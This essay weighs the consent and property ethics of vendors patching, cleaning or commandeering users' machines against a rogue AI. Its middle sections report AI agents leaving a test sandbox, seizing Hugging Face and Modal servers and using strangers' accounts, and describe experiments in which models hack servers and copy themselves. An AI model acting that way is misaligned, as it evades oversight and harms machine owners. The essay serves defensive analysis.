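# Hardening, cleaning and commandeering: what software vendors may do on users' machines to defend against a rogue AI

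## How software vendors reach users' machines, and why a rogue AI makes this matter

Vendor access is a software or security company's technical ability to change what runs on a customer's machine after the sale. Companies use it every day to fix bugs, and owners seldom notice. Vendors could use the same access to defend against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and users and that nobody controls any longer. They could close the security holes through which it would enter (hardening), delete its code from machines it has entered (cleaning), or borrow the machines' computing power and network connections to protect somebody else (commandeering). Because the machines belong to other people, these measures raise questions of consent and property as well as engineering.

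### Update channels

An update channel is the route by which a vendor sends new code to software already installed on a machine. Programmers first change the source code, the text they write, and a build system turns it into files a machine can run. The vendor then signs the files by using a program that computes a short fingerprint of them and combines it with a secret key that only the vendor holds. The vendor sends the resulting signature with the update. Every installed copy of the software already contains a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

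Software on the user's machine usually contacts the vendor's servers on a schedule and downloads any newer version. It checks the signature and discards the download if anyone has altered it. An installer with administrator rights then replaces the old files. The old code keeps running in memory until the program or the whole machine restarts, so a patched laptop that has not restarted may still be open to attack. Careful vendors release an update to a small share of machines first, watch for crashes, and widen the release over several days.

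The signature proves who sent the code and that nobody changed it on the way, but not what the code is for. Vendors can therefore use the channel that carries patches to send anything else they sign, including a program that deletes other programs or one that puts an idle processor to work. The main limits on vendors are contract, law and their own restraint.

A few companies have this kind of access to a large part of the world's computers. Microsoft reported 1.4 billion monthly active Windows devices in 2025, Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active Apple devices in January 2026, and Google reported three billion active Android devices in 2021. Google can update its own apps and services on Android devices, but the manufacturer usually issues the operating system updates.

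### Endpoint security agents

Security companies call laptops, phones and servers "endpoints" because network connections begin and end at them. An endpoint security agent is a program that watches such a machine for signs of attack and can intervene. The term predates today's AI agents and is unrelated to them. The agent needs deeper privileges than ordinary software to observe other programs, and on Windows it often runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It records which programs start, which files they change and which network addresses they contact, and sends much of this record to the vendor's servers for analysis.

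The agent can also act, either on instruction or under a standing rule. It can block a program from starting, delete or quarantine a file, or isolate the machine by cutting every network connection except the one to the security team's console. Many business products also let an analyst run commands on the machine remotely, which comes close to full control. The customer's own security staff usually give these instructions, but some customers pay the vendor's staff to do it.

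Security agents need new detection rules far more often than ordinary software needs updates, and the rules generally arrive without anyone at the machine agreeing to them. A single vendor can change millions of machines this way in little more than an hour. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty rules file and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had reached enough machines to crash 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than one percent of all Windows devices, and technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

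### Whose machine it is

The person who buys a personal laptop or phone usually also uses it, accepts the vendor's terms and can postpone updates. A vendor that needs permission therefore knows whom to ask, at least in principle. There are exceptions even at home, because families share tablets and the internet provider may own the router.

An employer-managed machine belongs to the employer, whose administrators choose the security agent, agree the contract with the vendor and decide when updates install. The employee often cannot refuse any of this and may not know the agent is there, yet may keep private messages and family photographs on the same disk. The vendor's customer is the employer, and if the vendor asked the employee for permission, it would be asking someone with no authority over the machine.

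An unsupported device still has an owner to ask, but its maker has stopped producing updates for it. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, when a large share of the world's PCs still ran it, and offered further security updates only to customers who enrolled. Routers, cameras and television boxes also lose support, with less publicity. Their owners may not think of them as computers, and the maker may have gone out of business, leaving nobody able to send updates. Any flaw discovered after the last update stays unpatched. This limits what vendors can do to defend against a rogue AI, since the machines easiest to take over are often the ones no vendor can reach.

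### What a rogue AI would use machines for

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it produces text only while a computer is doing arithmetic with them. The largest models have to run in data centers, and Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that this makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would need computing power, or compute, from somewhere else, and it might rent some or take other people's.

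Household devices can supply compute, though barely. In October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a version of Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model has 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), too many to fit in one box's memory. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, according to Anthropic's paper as cited in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, a 300-token answer would take almost 13 minutes.

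Machines with graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, are far more useful to a rogue AI than machines without them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built a prototype worm around this difference. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describes a design in which captured machines with graphics processors did the reasoning for lighter copies on devices too weak to run a model. The weak devices still extended the worm's reach.

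Storage on users' machines matters to a rogue AI because model weights are large. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up models to copy themselves, the largest of which takes up about 119 gigabytes. Keeping copies on different machines would let a rogue AI survive the loss of any one of them, and it could also store stolen data on the same disks.

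A rogue AI can also use a captured machine to attack others on the same network, since many networks trust traffic from inside more than traffic from outside. The machine also hides the source of an attack, because an attack that passes through a stranger's computer appears to come from the stranger. Copies of the AI that run in places its developer doesn't know about are hard to find and harder to stop all at once. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that there is "no centralized point to shut off".

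### What AI systems did in 2026

AI systems have already used outside machines in some of these ways. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off and no direct connection to the internet. The models, working as many separate agents, found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. It found no answers there but kept its access as a base for later attacks. Over the next days agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took full control of one of them.

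The agents also used accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. In a notice updated in July, OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts on four services. The agents relayed outgoing traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. The agents shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, also describes agents coordinating a hack that lasted several days.

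The agents were after test answers, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it noticed, so this was not a rogue AI in the full sense. But the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came only on July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an attacker it could not identify. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair because no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face and nobody at OpenAI stopped them for more than a week.

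An AI that copies itself onto someone's server goes further than one that operates the server remotely. In publicly known cases, AI systems have copied themselves onto machines they broke into only in experiments, and only after some prompting by researchers, though the prompts did not always ask for a copy. The clearest demonstration came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Air and colleagues gave a model one prompt, which told it to break into a server and install a working copy of itself there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, though it installed another model's weights because outside users cannot access Claude's own. In a further run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United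 States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next target and no human help.

The researchers had made the targets easy. Each server had one planted flaw, none of the usual defences, and the costly graphics processors that the model needed, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the wild is probably finding suitable servers that are both reachable and open to attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who described the result as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". If that is right, standard security measures should work against such intrusions, which is mildly good news for defenders.

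Anthropic's October study tested whether cheap devices would work instead. Its researchers released a worm among eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed single steps but could not combine them, though Anthropic estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had ordered the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. Anthropic calls the result an upper bound for that reason and concedes in its paper, as Saxton quotes it, that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

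Kurtzer's objection is sound for that experiment, because a test on machines left open is little evidence that a model can break in. Other teams did test the break-in. Palisade's models had to exploit a flaw to reach their targets, and the Toronto worm spread through an isolated network by exploiting publicly known weaknesses of a kind that companies commonly leave unpatched. Nobody has shown a system completing the whole sequence against well-defended machines, or starting it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

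Vendor access looks valuable because vendors can reach machines quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out to millions of machines in 78 minutes, while the Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of its network. Anthropic expects a worm built on small models to double its numbers every few days. A vendor could in principle get ahead of a slow worm, at least on machines that still receive updates. It would have to act quickly, because Guan and colleagues found that their prototype could exploit flaws within hours of their disclosure.

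*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for defences that act at this pace. It proposes a "digital immune system" of defensive AI that would spot and contain threats before any human knows that something is wrong, and that would protect small utilities, schools and local governments as well as large companies. Nouri has in mind organisations that choose to adopt such tools. Vendors could reach many more machines without waiting for users to choose, and a crisis would give them a reason to do so. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after a break-in at the company, pointed out that no usage policy bound the attacker, while the safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked the company's own forensic work. A rogue AI takes machines without permission, which raises the question of how far a defender who already has access to those machines may go.

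## How protecting a machine, cleaning it and using it differ

Hardening means making any change that keeps an attacker out of a machine, such as patching a flaw or turning off a risky setting. Cleaning means stopping or deleting hostile code. Commandeering means using a machine's processor, storage, bandwidth or network position for a defensive purpose beyond protecting that machine. For example, a security company would be commandeering its customers' machines if it ran an attack-detection model overnight on their idle graphics processors, and a router maker would be commandeering people's home routers if it sent traffic through them to overwhelm a rogue AI's servers.

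Hardening and cleaning are defined by what the vendor changes, while commandeering is defined by what the machine is used for. A single update can therefore fall into two categories, for example if it fixes a security flaw and also uses the processor to do work for other people. An update isn't commandeering just because it benefits others. Patching one laptop makes the whole network a little safer, because an attacker has one fewer machine to attack from, but it doesn't make the laptop do work for anyone else.

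"Commandeering" usually means taking property from people who have no say, as an army takes trucks in wartime. The word can still apply when a software vendor uses its customers' machines, even though many of those customers chose the product, accepted the terms and left automatic updates on. They agreed to have the software, but not necessarily to let the vendor use their machines for other work. Someone who gives a plumber a key to repair the boiler has not agreed to let him run a workshop in the basement, even if the workshop does good work and uses little electricity. If a vendor asks first and the owner knowingly agrees, the vendor is still commandeering the machine in the sense used here, but the owner has no complaint. Theories of consent differ on how much a vaguer agreement permits.

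### The three uses compared

| | Hardening | Cleaning | Commandeering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes on the machine** | The vendor replaces flawed code or closes a risky setting | The vendor stops hostile programs and deletes or quarantines their files | The machine runs a new task, stores other people's data or carries their traffic |
| **Who benefits** | The owner first, then anyone the machine could have been used to attack | The owner, and anyone the infected machine was attacking | Other people; the owner only as one member of the public |
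| **What the owner loses** | Usually a restart, sometimes a feature or an old program that no longer works | Sometimes harmless files deleted by mistake, or evidence of the break-in | Electricity, speed and bandwidth; possibly blame for traffic that came from the owner's address |
| **Whether it can be undone** | Often, by reinstalling the old version, which reopens the hole | Yes for quarantined files; deleted files need a backup | The task can stop at once, but nobody can recall traffic already sent |
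| **How long it lasts** | Until someone changes the code or setting again | The deletion takes moments, but the code can return if the hole stays open | As long as the vendor keeps the task running |

Commandeering is the easiest of the three to stop, and it can be cheap for the owner. A laptop that draws an extra 50 watts through an eight-hour night uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than ten cents at typical American prices. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 was meant to protect the machines that received it, but it cost their owners far more. If commandeering needs a stronger justification than hardening, the size of the owner's loss cannot be the only reason. Philosophers who study self-defence have proposed that it may also matter whether the defender makes use of the person harmed. Most of their examples involve killing, so their reasoning applies to laptops better than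 the severity of their verdicts does.

### Removing an obstacle and profiting from a presence

Warren Quinn reached this idea through the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it as a means than when they merely foresee it. The standard example compares a pilot who bombs civilians to terrify their government with one who bombs a factory knowing that civilians nearby will die. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defended a version of the doctrine by arguing that some harmful choices involve an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes".

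Quinn also distinguished two kinds of harm that people inflict as a means to an end. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) quotes Quinn's descriptions of one kind of agency that "benefits from the presence of the victim" and another that "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". Quinn thought it natural to find the first kind, which exploits the victim, harder to justify. McMahan adds that exploiting someone requires the person to be there, whereas removing an obstacle does not.

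In McMahan's own example, a murderer is chasing someone who can escape only by crossing a narrow, wobbly public bridge, and an innocent hiker is in the way. If the fugitive shakes the bridge until the hiker falls to her death, he removes an obstacle, and he would have been better off if she had not been there. Grabbing her as a shield against the murderer's bullets would be different, because without her he would have no shield.

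An unpatched router and a laptop that a rogue AI has already entered are both like the hiker on the bridge, because defenders would be better off if they had never been there. A vendor that wants to borrow the laptop's processor, however, benefits from the laptop being there. Quinn's distinction therefore groups hardening with cleaning and separates both from commandeering.

Hardening and cleaning may still be wrong in some cases. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to shake the hiker off the bridge to save one life, even though this would not use her. Similarly, a vendor whose patch destroys a clinic's records is accountable for that harm even if it did not use the clinic's computers.

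Some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, argues that there is no reason to think killings that exploit a victim are generally worse than killings that remove a threat. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, imagine a bomb beside some valuable books in a library. In the first version, people who want to save the books send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In the second, they carry the bomb to the far table where Mary is working and leave her there to die. Only the first version uses Mary, but the second seems no easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues conclude that people can show the same lack of respect whether or not they use anyone.

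Their example is persuasive about Mary, but it shows only that some harms are just as bad when they don't involve using anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), many philosophers who think outcomes aren't all that matters still hold that harm is harder to justify when it uses a person as a means. For machines, the distinction is best treated as one consideration among several, and it counts most when the options would otherwise burden owners about equally.

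### Quong's means principle

Quinn's examples concern people's bodies, but a vendor touches only their property. Jonathan Quong's means principle, from *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), covers both. Under the principle, as Parry quotes it in *The Scope of the Means Principle* (2021), it is wrong to harm people in pursuit of an objective if doing so involves using their bodies "or other things over which Y has a rightful prior claim", where Y is the person harmed. The exceptions are people who have a duty to bear the harm and people who have consented to it.

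Quong supports the extension to property with two stories about drowning. In the first, Albert and Betty are in the open sea near a piece of driftwood that can hold one person. Albert swims faster and reaches it first, so he survives and Betty drowns. In the second, Betty is wearing a life jacket that she bought with her fair share of resources. Albert steals it, and again he survives and she drowns. Most people think Albert does wrong only when he takes the life jacket, although the outcome is the same. Quong argues that this is because Albert used something of Betty's, which is the same type of wrong as pushing a person in front of a runaway trolley to stop it. For Quong, the point of owning something is that its usefulness to others does not give them a reason to use it without the owner's consent.

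Under a test Quong proposes, an act uses someone as a means if it could not have succeeded had that person and their rightful property been absent.

A vendor uses someone's machine if the vendor's aim depends on the machine existing. Patching a laptop to deny a rogue AI a foothold does not use the laptop, because the AI would have no foothold there if the laptop had never existed. Cleaning does not use the machine either, because hostile code cannot run on a machine that does not exist. Borrowing a machine's computing power, storage or position on a home network does use it, because the vendor could not get them without the machine.

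Quong counts more things as use than Quinn did, but the result for patching still holds. In an earlier article that Ross quotes, Quong argues that people who block an escape route have a claim to the space they occupy, so killing them to get past takes advantage of something that is theirs. A patch also takes up the owner's disk space and runs on the owner's processor. But the fugitive on the bridge could not cross without the spot where the hiker is standing, while the vendor needs the disk and processor only because the machine exists and has a security hole. If they were gone, the vendor would still achieve its aim.

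### Why the description of the aim matters

These results depend on describing the vendor's aim as leaving the AI no foothold. If the aim is instead to keep this particular laptop working for its owner, the vendor cannot succeed without the laptop, so patching it counts as using it under the test. A surgeon uses a patient in the same sense, because the operation cannot succeed without the patient. This is not a problem for the principle, which forbids only harmful use, because the patient and the laptop's owner normally benefit.

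Suppose a router carries traffic to a small hospital, and its vendor issues an update that makes it discard a rogue AI's messages. If the vendor wants to stop the AI from taking over the router, removing the router would work just as well. But if the vendor wants the router to filter traffic for the hospital, removing it would not work, because the attack might reach the hospital by another path. In that case the vendor is using the owner's equipment to protect somebody else, so the update is commandeering even if it adds only a few lines of code.

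Vendors could exploit this test by describing their aims broadly. A company that borrows processors might say that it aimed to protect the hospital, that it could have done so with rented servers, and that it therefore didn't need the borrowed machines. But the test has to apply to the plan the company carried out, and a plan to run a program on this laptop cannot succeed without the laptop, whatever else the company might have done.

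The company might also insist that it wanted only the processor time and never meant to slow anyone's computer down. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a similar excuse for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the war ends. If people intend as a means only what their plans strictly require, hardly any harm counts as intended, and the doctrine forbids almost nothing. Quinn's answer was that it is enough for someone to deliberately involve the victims in something that furthers a purpose through their involvement, and for them to be harmed as a result, even if the harm is not intended. A vendor that borrows processors does this, so the slowdown counts against it.

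McMahan objects that Quinn's wording also covers freak accidents. If a man asks his uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle, the man has involved him in his plans and harm has followed. Quinn avoided such results by applying the doctrine only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention behind them. This makes the owner's agreement decisive for a commandeered machine, because a vendor with the owner's permission to use the processor violates no right of the owner's by using it.

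The means principle covers only harmful use, which also limits what it can show about commandeering. Running a task for a minute on an idle desktop would use the machine but do so little harm that the principle would hardly apply. Quong's reason for the principle covers more cases. If using people's property without consent is wrong because it takes some of their control over their share of the world, then the owner could reasonably object to that minute of use even if it did no damage, because it would still take some of their control.

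### Parry's objections

Jonathan Parry accepts that using people is wrong in a special way, but disputes where Quong draws the boundaries. One dispute concerns failing to help, which matters for cleaning because a vendor may decide to leave an infection alone. Fischer and colleagues recount two medical cases from Quinn. In one, doctors who are short of resources treat the patients they can cure most easily and leave the stubborn cases. In the other, doctors leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. Similarly, a security company with too few staff might postpone the hardest infections. Another company might let a rogue AI keep running on a few customers' laptops to study it, and only this company would be benefiting from its customers' infections.

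Quong holds that failing to help people violates the means principle only if they had a right to be helped. A customer who pays for protection has such a right, much as a client has a right against a bodyguard, but the owner of a router that its maker stopped supporting years ago probably doesn't. Parry disagrees. In Parry's example, Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a trolley that will otherwise paralyse five people. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide so that his body will slow the trolley. If she had instead left Billy to help five other people elsewhere, he would have had no right to complain, so his right to rescue seems too weak to explain what she did wrong. Parry concludes that she wrongs Billy by using him. On this view, the owner of the unsupported router could also object if a vendor left it infected in order to study the infection.

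Parry next objects to Quong's view that an agent's state of mind is irrelevant to whether an act uses someone. Parry changes the story so that Sarah would lose an arm if she caught Billy, a sacrifice nobody could demand of her. If she holds back to save her arm, she does nothing wrong. But if she is willing to lose the arm and holds back so that Billy's body will stop the trolley, Parry thinks she does wrong, even though she behaves the same way in both cases. Two companies that leave the same router infected, one because cleaning it costs too much and the other because it makes a good specimen, would differ in the same way. Quong answers that theories based on intention also have awkward cases, and Parry agrees that the example does not settle the matter. But Quong's own test requires saying what would count as success, and it is hard to see how to do that for a vendor without asking what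 the vendor was trying to achieve.

The objection to Quong's principle most relevant to machines concerns property. A trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill Barry. Many people think turning it is permissible. But suppose the bystander needs Barry's wrench to move the switch. Under Quong's principle, turning the trolley would then be as bad as pushing Barry in front of it. Parry reports that Quong accepts this conclusion, though many others find it implausible.

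In Parry's harder version of the case, fifteen people are in danger, and the bystander can divert the trolley towards Barry with Barry's wrench, or towards three other people with a branch that nobody owns. If killing one to save five is permissible, killing three to save fifteen presumably is too. Under Quong's principle, the bystander may then kill the three but not Barry, because the wrench is Barry's. A defender against a rogue AI could face a milder version of this choice. Borrowing one company's server might crash it, while using the defender's own equipment might crash three servers belonging to others as a side effect. It would be strange if the more destructive plan were the only acceptable one just because the other plan uses someone else's server.

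Quong works out who rightfully owns what before applying the means principle. Generalizing from the wrench, Parry argues that if property brings this kind of moral protection, buying things shifts danger onto other people without their agreement, and people who own more are better protected. In Parry's view, the argument about what ownership should include must take these effects into account. Owners might, for instance, lack an exclusive right to their property in cases like the one with fifteen lives at stake.

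This weakens the case against commandeering only in extreme cases. Parry's examples involve a choice between lives and a wrench, so they don't support letting a vendor take over laptops whenever it would be useful. They do give a reason to treat property less strictly than bodies, but that reason is weaker for a machine such as an insulin pump, because commandeering one can directly harm the patient's body.

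### Shared security data and neighbour scanning

Security products already do things that are hard to classify. When an endpoint security agent finds a suspicious file, it commonly sends the file, or a short fingerprint of it, to the vendor. If the vendor's analysts or software judge the file hostile, they write a detection rule and send it to every customer. The vendor has then used a little of one machine's bandwidth, and some information about what was on its disk, to help protect millions of others.

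Quong's test gives an unstable answer for shared data when it is applied to one machine at a time. If only one machine had seen the file, the rule would not exist without it, so the vendor has used that machine. If ten thousand machines sent the same file, the vendor could have done without any one of them, which suggests that it used none. That cannot be right, because a company that borrowed a million processors could then excuse itself in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related puzzle in which 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into a bath to drown someone, when 100 litres would be enough. No helper makes a difference, yet it seems plausible that the victim may use force against one of them to escape. For shared data, it is more sensible to imagine all the contributing machines absent together. The vendor would then have no data and no rule, so it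 does use them.

Whether this amounts to commandeering depends on what the machine does beyond protecting itself. One practical test is to suppose the vendor had no other customers. It would still need to examine the suspicious file to protect the machine that sent it, and reusing the answer for everyone else requires no more work from that machine. Ordinary reporting of this kind is therefore protection with a useful by-product. If the agent also uploads thousands of harmless files to help the vendor train a better detector, the machine is working mainly for others, since a vendor with a single customer would have much less reason to collect them. This is commandeering, though usually a mild form, and the harm depends less on bandwidth than on whether the files contain anything private. Customers also receive rules that came from other people's machines, which makes the arrangement fairer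 but doesn't show that anyone agreed to it.

In neighbour scanning, the agent sends short messages to nearby network addresses and works out from the replies which devices are there and whether they run outdated software. A vendor usually cannot do this from outside the network, because home and office routers block most incoming connections. The scan needs a machine that is already inside, so under Quong's test it counts as using the machine.

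Whether scanning the local network is commandeering again depends on the purpose. An agent that scans in order to refuse connections from an infected television is protecting its own laptop. If it reports every device it finds so that the vendor can map where a rogue AI might be hiding, it is using the laptop for other people's benefit. When a company owns both the laptops and the printers, such reporting is still commandeering by definition, but the company also benefits, and a clear agreement with it can cover all of the scanning and reporting. On an apartment building's shared network, the devices may belong to a dozen households. A scan can crash a neighbor's old printer or set off a neighbor's intrusion alarm. The laptop's owner would appear responsible, and the neighbors never agreed to anything with the vendor.

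## What users agree to when they accept updates and security software

Most people give a vendor access to their machine by ticking a box or leaving a default setting alone, and the vendor may rely on that for years. Hardly anyone disputes that these users agreed to something, but people disagree about what philosophers call the scope of consent, the range of actions that a person's consent permits.

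Suppose Ruth sets up a new laptop and accepts automatic updates "to keep your device secure". Over the next year, the vendor does three things without asking her. It patches a flaw in the laptop's Wi-Fi software, later deletes a program that a rogue AI had installed, and then, for several weeks, uses her graphics processor between midnight and six in the morning to look for attacks on hospitals.

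### Three accounts of scope

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts of what Ruth has permitted. On the mental account, consent is a state of mind, and it permits exactly what the person intends to permit. Defenders of this account value consent because it gives us control over what others may do to us, and they think having to communicate it would make that control harder to exercise.

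The successful communication account adds that the person who receives consent must correctly interpret the giver as intending to permit the action. The argument for this is also about control, since we don't really control other people's behaviour unless they act because we agreed.

Dougherty rejects both accounts because both require the giver to intend the permission. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the problem with a homeowner who tells a friend "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The friend's dog is a Labrador, and the invitation seems to cover it even if the homeowner privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Similarly, if Ruth thinks "but never on a Sunday" as she accepts updates, it is hard to believe that a Sunday patch wrongs her.

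On Dougherty's own evidential account, the purpose of consent is to let us justify our actions, if someone challenges them, by pointing out that the person agreed. A justification between two people has to rest on something both can be expected to accept, which rules out private thoughts. Dougherty concludes that people consent through behaviour that expresses their will, and that the evidence about how to interpret this behaviour determines what they have consented to.

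Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the resulting Due Diligence Principle in full. An action falls within someone's consent if and only if three conditions hold:

- The person has given consent and has not withdrawn it.
- The available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they intended it to apply to this action.
- The "enhanced" evidence, which includes whatever the other party had a duty to find out, also supports that interpretation.

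Evidence is reliable only if neither party could reasonably deny that it bears on the question. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

| | Patching the flaw | Deleting the hostile program | Borrowing the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental account** | Permitted, if Ruth meant to allow security fixes in general | Permitted only if her idea of security included removing programs | Not permitted, because she never intended it |
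| **Successful communication account** | Permitted, if the vendor understood her that way | Permitted only if she meant it and the vendor understood that she did | Not permitted, because she never communicated it |
| **Evidential account** | Permitted, because the wording and common practice support it | Permitted if the program is plainly hostile, doubtful if Ruth might want it | Not permitted, because she agreed to protect "your device" and the vendor could have asked about more |

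The three accounts agree about patching and borrowing, so a vendor can judge both without settling the philosophical dispute. Deletion is less clear. Common practice supports the vendor, since Microsoft has sent a malware removal tool through Windows Update since 2005, but Ruth may not know that.

The communication account also fits mass-market software badly, because nobody at the company interprets Ruth's click and a server simply records it as a setting. To apply the account, we have to assume that the people who designed the setup screen understood in advance what users would mean by accepting.

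On Dougherty's view, the vendor wouldn't have Ruth's consent even if she would be delighted to help hospitals. Ichikawa recounts an example from the book in which an anarchist is willing to let anybody use their property but has never told anyone. A joyrider who breaks into the anarchist's car and drives it still acts without consent.

### Content and moral scope

When Ruth clicked, she could not have known which flaws the vendor would later fix. Manson, in an entry also titled *The Scope of Consent*, explains why this needn't matter. An act of consent has a content, which is that someone may do something, and a normative scope, which is what the act makes permissible. The two can differ. If a thief threatens to kill the owner of a motorbike unless she signs a form letting him take it, the form's content is clear, but signing it permits nothing.

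Consent can also permit things the giver never had in mind. A patient who lets a clinician take blood permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland, even if neither of them knows where it was made. Manson argues that nobody needs permission to use Scottish things, and that consent has to deal only with the kinds of action that would be wrong without it, such as puncturing someone's skin. In the same way, Ruth doesn't need to know which programming language a patch is written in. But running other people's work on her laptop does require her permission, because it would be wrong without it, whatever else she had agreed to.

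Manson also describes consent as broad but bounded. People who donate samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research, can agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. They haven't agreed to let the biobank sell their data or give it to the police. Consent to security updates works in much the same way. It covers fixes for flaws that nobody has discovered yet, but not everything a vendor could send through an update channel.

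Most agreements leave much unspoken, so Manson suggests that people should point out any departure from what everyone assumes. A patient with a phobia of Scottish objects should mention it. Theorists disagree about whether the clinician wrongs her if she could easily have mentioned it but didn't, and Manson leaves the question open. Applied to software, this means Ruth should speak up if she has an unusual objection to patches. But if a vendor wants to borrow processors, the vendor should speak up, because it is the one departing from normal practice.

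### Objections to the evidential account

Woodard doubts that Dougherty's account is consistent. Dougherty holds that nobody consents by accident, because consent takes deliberate behaviour, but that the scope of people's consent depends on evidence they may not control. Woodard asks why control should matter for whether people consent but not for what they consent to. Dougherty concedes that allowing accidental consent would make the theory more unified, but resists this change because people could then use someone's carelessness to justify sex with them.

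This matters for software because much of what users accept, they accept barely deliberately. A user who never notices that automatic updates are on has expressed nothing about them. If consent must be deliberate, that user hasn't consented even to patches, and the vendor needs some other justification for installing them.

Woodard also suggests that people who think the scope of consent depends on intention could reply that the friend had no consent to bring the Labrador but did nothing blameworthy, because the invitation seemed to cover it. Another objection is that Dougherty's principle gives too little guidance. To apply it, people have to weigh conventions, history, personality and how much trouble it would be to ask, and then decide what is reasonable, which is what they will disagree about in a dispute. That objection is fair for houseguests, but vendors have an easier task because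 they write the on-screen text themselves and can test how users understand it before relying on it.

Ichikawa argues that Dougherty turns duties of care into facts about consent. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a medical procedure in faltering English, and the doctor ought to check that the patient understands. Under Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, the patient's consent doesn't cover the procedure until the doctor has enough evidence. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks, the consent does cover it, although the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa thinks it makes more sense to say that the patient consented all along, and that a doctor who fails to check is reckless but doesn't commit an assault. Dougherty's earlier article *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* described due diligence as a duty to investigate, which is closer to what Ichikawa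 wants.

Ichikawa's other objection concerns hidden preferences. If many patients in a town distrust doctors who trained abroad, then on Dougherty's view a foreign-trained doctor would need evidence that each patient didn't mind, and operating without it would count as assault even on patients who had no such prejudice. A vendor with a billion users faces a similar problem, because some of them will object to almost anything it does. Dougherty could answer that the evidence can be sufficient even if a few users object. That seems right for patches, but objections to lending out a processor are unlikely to be rare.

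Ichikawa's version seems better for deletion. If Ruth did mean to have malware removed, she can complain that a vendor was careless to delete a suspicious file without checking whether she needed it, but not that it acted without her consent. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a vendor that borrows her processor, since she never agreed to that in any sense.

### What the licences permit

The short phrase on a setup screen usually comes with a long licence, which a vendor could argue permits more. Under the Windows 11 licence (Microsoft, 2024), users agree to receive "system and app updates" automatically and "without any additional notice". The clause doesn't limit these updates to security. Read literally, it might cover a program that borrows the user's processor, if Microsoft delivered it as part of an app. A separate clause on activation, the check that a copy of Windows is genuine,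 expressly permits one narrow kind of cleaning, in which the software replaces "any tampered Microsoft software" with genuine copies.

The terms of consumer antivirus software are just as easy to accept. Under Gen Digital's *License and Services Agreement*, which covers Norton products, people accept by "clicking an acceptance button, installing, or using the software". The wording matters less when the software deletes malware, because people buy it to do that. Ruth's purchase would be better evidence of what she wanted than any clause in the agreement.

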